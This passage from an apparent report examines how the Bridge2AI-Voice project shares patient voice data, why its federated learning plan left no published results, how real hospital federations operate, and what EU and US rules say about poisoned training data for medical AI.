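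Bridge2AI-Voice began with a plan for federated learning. In September 2022 Owkin (2022), a French-American AI company, announced that it would deploy the technology across several of the project's research centres to show that they could do joint research while keeping voice data private. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) was to provide up to $14 million for the whole project. The grant record in NIH RePORTER's *Bridge2AI* also lists federated learning among the aims.

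The project later published a central dataset, whose first version appeared in 2024. PhysioNet's *New Dataset* (2025) announced a February 2025 release on PhysioNet, a platform for sharing medical research data. That release had features from 12,523 recordings of 306 people at five sites. Version 4.0.0 has features from 48,226 recordings of 1,370 people, still from five sites. The project aims to collect 10,000 voices, according to the University of South Florida's *Landmark AI project led by USF Health harnesses voice to diagnose disease*.

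Searches of the web, medical literature and preprints found no published results from the federated part. Bridge2AI's *Deploy a Federated Learning System for analysis of voice data* explains how federated learning could be used on the recordings but names no deployment. Bridge2AI's *VOICE Dataset Documentation*, written for an early version, describes data collection as "supported by federated learning technology". The documentation for version 4.0.0 doesn't mention federated learning. *Translating AI research into reality*, an account of the project's 2025 symposium by Salvi Cruz, Toghranegar and colleagues (2026), doesn't mention it either, although it discusses synthetic data, removing identifying details and other ways to protect voices.

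The grant period listed by NIH ended on August 31, 2026. Owkin may have run tests that it never published, so this record doesn't show that federated learning failed for technical reasons. A simpler explanation is that the project didn't need it. Bensoussan and colleagues asked participants for consent to share their data, and a project that can legally share data centrally gains much less from keeping the data at separate sites.

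### Controlled access as a third option

Hospitals have an option between open pooling and federated learning. Bridge2AI-Voice, for example, keeps a central collection and limits who can use each part of it.

Researchers who want the acoustic features must register and sign an agreement. PhysioNet's *Bridge2AI Voice Registered Access Agreement*, published with an earlier version of the dataset, bars them from trying to identify participants or passing the data to outsiders who haven't signed. They must report breaches immediately and destroy the data when they no longer need them. Companies may use the data for commercial research.

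The recordings have stricter access conditions. PhysioNet's *Raw Audio Data Access for Bridge2AI Voice Adult Cohort is via Synapse* (2026) directs researchers to an access committee and requires their institution to sign off. A researcher with only the published features couldn't repeat the embedding step in the Parkinson's study, because wav2vec 2.0 computes its embeddings from the audio itself.

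| | Registered access to features | Controlled access to recordings | Federated learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| What researchers receive | Features and clinical data | Recordings | A shared model |
| Who can listen to the recordings | The project | The project and approved researchers | Each hospital, to its own |
| Main protection for patients | Less identifying data and a contract | Committee approval and a contract | Recordings stay at the hospital |
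| Response to bad data | The project corrects the dataset | The project corrects the dataset | The hospital corrects its data and the sites retrain |

Controlled access makes poisoning easier to investigate. The published data include a code for each collection site, so a researcher can check whether one site's recordings cause unusual errors. The project can also withdraw bad recordings for everyone at once, but this does not undo their effect on models already trained on them.

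The disadvantage is that patients' privacy depends on every approved researcher following the contract and keeping the data secure. A single breach could expose recordings from all five sites. Someone who corrupted the central collection could also affect every model built from it, including models at institutions that never worked together.

A federation of hospitals could also apply for controlled-access recordings and use them as an independent test set, or as the trusted data that defences such as FLTrust need. Bridge2AI-Voice would suit an English-language federation best, since only 23 participants completed the protocol in Spanish.

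### Federations that connect real hospitals

Hospitals run federated training outside simulations, at least for medical images. *Overcoming data scarcity through multi-center federated learning for organs-at-risk segmentation* (2026) describes a model, trained at two sites, that outlines organs in scans of children who need radiotherapy. One site was on the network of the German Cancer Research Center and the other at University Medical Center Utrecht, which also ran the server.

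The hospitals' firewalls blocked a direct connection, so the German site uploaded its model to a cloud storage service, and a program in Utrecht downloaded it and passed it to the server. The new shared model returned by the same route. Simulations leave out such workarounds, but anyone who gained access to the storage account might be able to replace a model in transit. Digital signatures would let each side detect a replacement, but they wouldn't reveal that a hospital had trained its model on bad data. With only two sites, the server also couldn't use a median to limit the damage from such a model.

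*Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* (2026) presents an open-source platform for running such projects repeatedly. Its developers list differences in computing equipment, security rules, data preparation and governance as the main obstacles to real deployments. They cite the small median loss of accuracy that Diniz and colleagues found, and accept it in exchange for leaving data where they are. They do not claim that federated learning improves accuracy.

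The federated studies of disease detection and impaired speech described earlier all used simulated sites. It is unclear whether any group of hospitals currently uses federated learning to train a model on patients' speech.

### Legal duties in the European Union

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, meaning attacks that manipulate training data. It also covers tampering with pre-trained components, which would include a backdoored speech network. Article 10 covers honest mistakes by requiring training data to be as free of errors as possible.

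Abtahi and colleagues write that the Act lacks specific requirements for adversarial testing of medical devices. Article 15 indeed prescribes no particular test, but a developer would still have to take poisoning into account.

These duties don't yet apply to a speech-based diagnostic device. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed them. It is a separate law from the wider Digital Omnibus described earlier. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the main dates are:

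| Rules | Date they apply |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | February 2, 2025 |
| General-purpose AI models | August 2, 2025 |
| Most other rules, including most transparency duties | August 2, 2026 |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that negotiators rejected a proposal to take medical devices out of the EU AI Act's main high-risk regime. The devices will therefore have to meet both the Act and the EU's existing device rules, though the European Commission will be able to limit duplicate requirements. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation* (2025) on simplifying the device rules could change this arrangement because it also covers the AI Act's list of product laws.

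Developers also lack most of the technical standards that would help them comply. A company that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. By October 2026, only one such standard for high-risk AI was available, and it covered quality management.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation already requires manufacturers to manage information security risks in their software, and the GDPR requires hospitals to protect the integrity of patients' data. Neither law gives specific instructions for poisoned training data. A federation that only does scientific research may remain outside the AI Act even after 2028, because the Act exempts systems developed solely for that purpose.

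Once the high-risk rules apply, most of the duties will fall on the provider, the organisation that puts the system on the market. In a federation, the provider would be responsible for training data it has never seen. It would therefore need contracts that let it require checks at each hospital or have an independent auditor inspect the recordings and diagnoses there.

### Guidance in the United States

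Abtahi and colleagues say the US Food and Drug Administration's approach focuses on monitoring a device throughout its life. Developers can also submit a plan in advance for how they will change a model after approval. The team argues that this framework mainly addresses gradual declines in performance and does too little about deliberate attacks.

The FDA documents that they cite date from 2017 to 2023. The agency's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software goes further and lists data poisoning as a cybersecurity threat. Such guidance recommends what developers should submit but isn't binding. US law does require makers of internet-connected medical devices to have a plan to find and fix security weaknesses, but it doesn't specify how to check training data that stay at hospitals.
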